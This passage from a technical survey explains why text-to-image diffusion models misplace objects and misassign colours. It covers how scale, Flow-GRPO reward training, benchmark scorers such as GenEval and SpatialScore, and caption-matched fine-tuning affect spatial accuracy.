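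Real errors are not independent. A colour swap makes two attributes wrong at once, so for the same error rate per attribute, more pictures are entirely right than multiplying the per-attribute accuracies predicts. Okawa and colleagues also defined accuracy as a product of three probabilities, so part of the sudden rise they saw comes from the measure itself. They used pictures with only one object, so their model never had to keep two objects' attributes apart. They caution against applying the results directly to large models.

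The experiment also shows that gaps in the training data can cause errors. When trained on one set of combinations, the model drew small triangles instead of small circles. Further training on a missing combination did not correct this, and in some cases it erased what the model had already learned.

### What model size adds

The larger versions of GLIDE and IF gave objects the right colours more often than the smaller ones did, but the larger versions of IF were little better at placing objects correctly relative to one another.

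VISOR scores listed by Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can draw both objects more often without arranging them any better. GLIDE, presumably in its small public version, drew both objects in 3.4% of pictures, and DALL-E 2 did so in 63.9%. When both objects appeared, GLIDE arranged them correctly 59.1% of the time and DALL-E 2 did so 59.3% of the time.

For newer models, size is hard to separate from everything else. These are SpatialGenEval scores from Wang and colleagues, in per cent:

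| Model | Parameters | Attributes | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-alpha | 0.6 billion | 49.3 | 29.2 |
| PixArt-sigma | 0.6 billion | 67.6 | 43.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2 billion | 72.1 | 46.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8 billion | 72.0 | 44.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 20 billion | 77.2 | 55.6 |

The two PixArt models are the same size but differ by 14 points on position. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has four times as many parameters as Stable Diffusion 3 Medium but scores no higher. Qwen-Image is the largest of the five and scores highest, but it also uses a large language model as its text encoder and has different training data, so we can't tell from the table which of these differences raised its score.

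### How reward training works

Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting noise. Reward training, a form of reinforcement learning, instead rewards it for finished pictures that match the prompt. Flow-GRPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, works as follows:

1. The model generates a group of images for one prompt, such as "a photo of a bench left of a bear".
2. A program scores each image. With GenEval's checks, an image earns part of the reward for containing the right objects and the rest for the right position or colours.
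3. The method compares each image's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group by computing an advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$.
4. Training makes the denoising steps that led to above-average images more likely and those that led to below-average images less likely, with a limit on the size of each change.
5. The updated model generates a group for the next prompt.

If four images receive rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training makes the model more likely to produce images like the first and less likely to produce images like the last. If all four receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

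Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX are flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models. Their samplers normally add no randomness after the starting noise, so Flow-GRPO adds noise at each step to make the model generate different pictures during reward training. To save time, it trains with 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40.

The method penalises the model for moving too far from its original predictions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached the same GenEval score with or without this penalty, but an automated measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it, compared with 4.01 when it was used.

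### From one benchmark to another

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts built from GenEval's templates, after removing those that matched the test. For the rows on new object types, they trained on 60 types and tested on 20 others:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GenEval, position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| GenEval, colour attribution | 0.52 | 0.86 |
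| Position, new object types | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Colour attribution, new object types | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| T2I-CompBench++, left, right, above, below or near | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| T2I-CompBench++, colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| T2I-CompBench++, texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |

The model also placed unfamiliar objects well, so it did not just memorise where particular objects go. On T2I-CompBench++, which uses different objects and wording, it improved a lot on placement but little or not at all on attributes. The training mix contained more than twice as many position prompts as colour-attribution prompts, which may partly explain the difference.

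*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists an overall GenEval score of 0.97 for TempFlow-GRPO, compared with 0.95 for the earlier Flow-GRPO.

GenEval often rejects correct pictures, so a model that almost never fails it has probably learned to draw pictures that suit GenEval's detector, as well as learning the task.

Tang and colleagues found that this kind of training can do real damage. They compared the original FLUX.1-dev with a version trained on GenEval's scorer and one trained on SpatialScore, a scorer of their own. TIIF-Bench and UniGenBench++ test short and long prompts, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, and DPG-Bench tests how well images match complex prompts:

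| Test | Original | GenEval reward | SpatialScore reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIIF-Bench, basic relations, short prompts | 0.769 | 0.851 | 0.875 |
| TIIF-Bench, basic relations, long prompts | 0.758 | 0.577 | 0.845 |
| UniGenBench++, 2D layout, short prompts | 0.766 | 0.726 | 0.875 |
| UniGenBench++, 2D layout, long prompts | 0.819 | 0.445 | 0.891 |
| DPG-Bench, overall | 82.91 | 57.02 | 85.03 |

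The version trained on GenEval's short templates lost much of its ability to follow long prompts. It left out objects such as candles and a tent, and drew maps and jackets floating in the air. Training that improves results on short prompts can therefore make results on long ones worse. This is consistent with the transfer that Liu and colleagues found, because T2I-CompBench++ also uses short prompts.

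### Better scorers

To build SpatialScore, Tang and colleagues had GPT-5 write detailed prompts and then change one or more spatial relations in each. In one pair, a frying pan and a kettle swap places on a stove. The same image generator made both images, and people checked that the first matched the original prompt and the second did not. This produced more than 80,000 pairs.

They then trained a vision-language model to give the correct picture a higher score than the altered one. If the scores are $s_w$ and $s_l$, the model's probability of choosing correctly is

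$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_w-s_l)}},$$

so a lead of 2 points gives 88%. On 365 new pairs, SpatialScore preferred the right picture 95.8% of the time, slightly more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (95.1%) and far more often than the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B (76.4%).

FLUX.1-dev improved on GenEval even though it had not trained on the benchmark's scorer or templates. Its position score rose from 0.19 to 0.37 and its colour-attribution score from 0.45 to 0.66. Leaving out fewer objects seems to explain only part of this. Dividing each score by the two-object score gives a rough success rate among pictures that contain both objects, and that rate rose from 23% to 40% for position and from 56% to 72% for colours. The position score of 0.37 is still far below the 0.99 that Liu and colleagues reached with a different model by training on GenEval directly.

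SpatialReward, from Zhou and colleagues, checks facts one by one. A language model first turns the prompt into a list of requirements. Detectors then check the objects, colours, directions and depths, and a vision-language model uses the detected boxes to judge more complex relations. Zhou and colleagues trained two models with this reward:

| Test | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
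| GenEval, position | 0.28 → 0.98 | 0.67 → 0.99 |
| GenEval, colour attribution | 0.58 → 0.91 | 0.76 → 0.94 |
| SpatRelBench, complex relations | 0.22 → 0.43 | 0.23 → 0.52 |
| SpatRelBench, orientation | 0.07 → 0.26 | 0.04 → 0.32 |
| DPG-Bench, overall | 83.96 → 84.08 | 83.84 → 84.19 |

The DPG-Bench scores hardly changed, so these models did not show the damage that Tang and colleagues observed. The SpatRelBench gains are weaker evidence of transfer, because that benchmark also uses specialised detection models, and a model could learn to raise both scores in the same way.

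The choice of scorer made a large difference. Stable Diffusion's position score was 0.28 before reward training. With the same 100,000 prompts and training settings, using the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL as the scorer lowered it to 0.24, while UnifiedReward, a general scorer of image quality and prompt matching, raised it to 0.81, and SpatialReward raised it to 0.98.

### Supervised training on matched captions

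A simpler method is to keep the ordinary loss and supply better examples. To build the SpatialT2I dataset, Wang and colleagues gave 1,100 detailed prompts to 14 image generators, which produced 15,400 pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rewrote each prompt to match what the picture showed, so even a picture with a misplaced object got a correct caption.

Further training on this dataset raised Stable Diffusion XL's overall SpatialGenEval score from 41.2% to 45.4%, its position score from 32.0% to 38.6% and its attribute score from 52.8% to 55.7%. The overall scores of two models of other types, UniWorld-V1 and OmniGen2, rose by 5.7 and 4.4 points, though OmniGen2's attribute score fell by 1.8 points.

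The training prompts did not overlap with the test prompts, but Wang and colleagues created both in the same way, so the gains may be smaller on other kinds of prompt. Some of the improvement may also come from imitating stronger generators. They compared training pictures from three generators, and those from Qwen-Image, the best of the three, helped most.

### What the gains imply about the cause

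Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's position score for unfamiliar objects from 0.26 to 0.84 by training the denoiser without changing its design. This would have been impossible if the text vectors had lacked the information about which object goes where, or if the latent grid had been too coarse to show it. At least for short prompts, then, the text vectors and latent grid were already good enough for the model to place objects correctly, but its original training had not made it do so reliably.

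Attribute and placement errors could come from the captions or from the loss. Reward training changes both, because every prompt specifies what to draw and the reward depends on drawing it. Liu and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO did much better than supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that the objective matters as well as the data. The modest gains from ORCA's extra loss also suggest this, though that model was too weak for the result to be conclusive.

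The argument is weaker for complicated scenes. After training with SpatialReward, FLUX.1-dev still failed about half of SpatRelBench's tests of complex relations. More training might fix those errors too, but they could also come from limits in the text encoder or the denoiser that don't show up in prompts with only two objects.
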